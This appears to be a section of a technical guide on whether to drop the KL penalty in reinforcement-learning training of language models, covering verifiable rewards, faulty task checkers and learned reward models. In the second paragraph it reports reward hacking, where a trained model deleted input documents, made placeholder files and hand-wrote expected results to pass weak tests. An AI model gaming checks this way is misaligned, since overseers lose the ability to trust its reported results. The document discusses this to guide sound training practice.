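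### When removing the penalty is safe

Removing the penalty is safest when a program can reliably check the answer, because the policy then has few reward errors to exploit. In the rule-based mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, training without a penalty matched or outperformed training at β = 0.05. The remaining risks are instability and lost diversity, which a developer can detect by tracking entropy and Pass@k. The checker can also score held-out problems, so choosing a checkpoint takes little extra work.

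A reward that comes from a program can still be unreliable. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their 14,601 terminal tasks, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% as giving away the answer. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks raised the trained 9B model's Terminal-Bench Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%. Even after the repairs, a light check found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders under the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but a weaker test might have rewarded them. Repairing a faulty checker is a better first step than restoring the penalty, because a penalty only slows the policy's progress towards exploiting the checker's errors.

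With a learned reward model, removing the KL penalty (β = 0) is reasonable only if someone can stop the run in time. Ackermann and colleagues' unregularized runs did poorly on AlpacaFarm and with an AI judge. Early stopping requires frequent checkpoints and a judge that does not share the reward model's errors. A team should also run at least one comparison with a modest penalty, because the equivalence Gao and colleagues found between the penalty and early stopping may not hold for its settings.

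A team without such a judge can't tune β properly either, but a conservative penalty still has an advantage over none. It limits how far the optimal policy can move, however long the run lasts, while an unpenalized policy can keep drifting until someone stops training. The same caution applies when training combines checked answers with reward model scores, because the policy can raise its total reward by exploiting the reward model alone.
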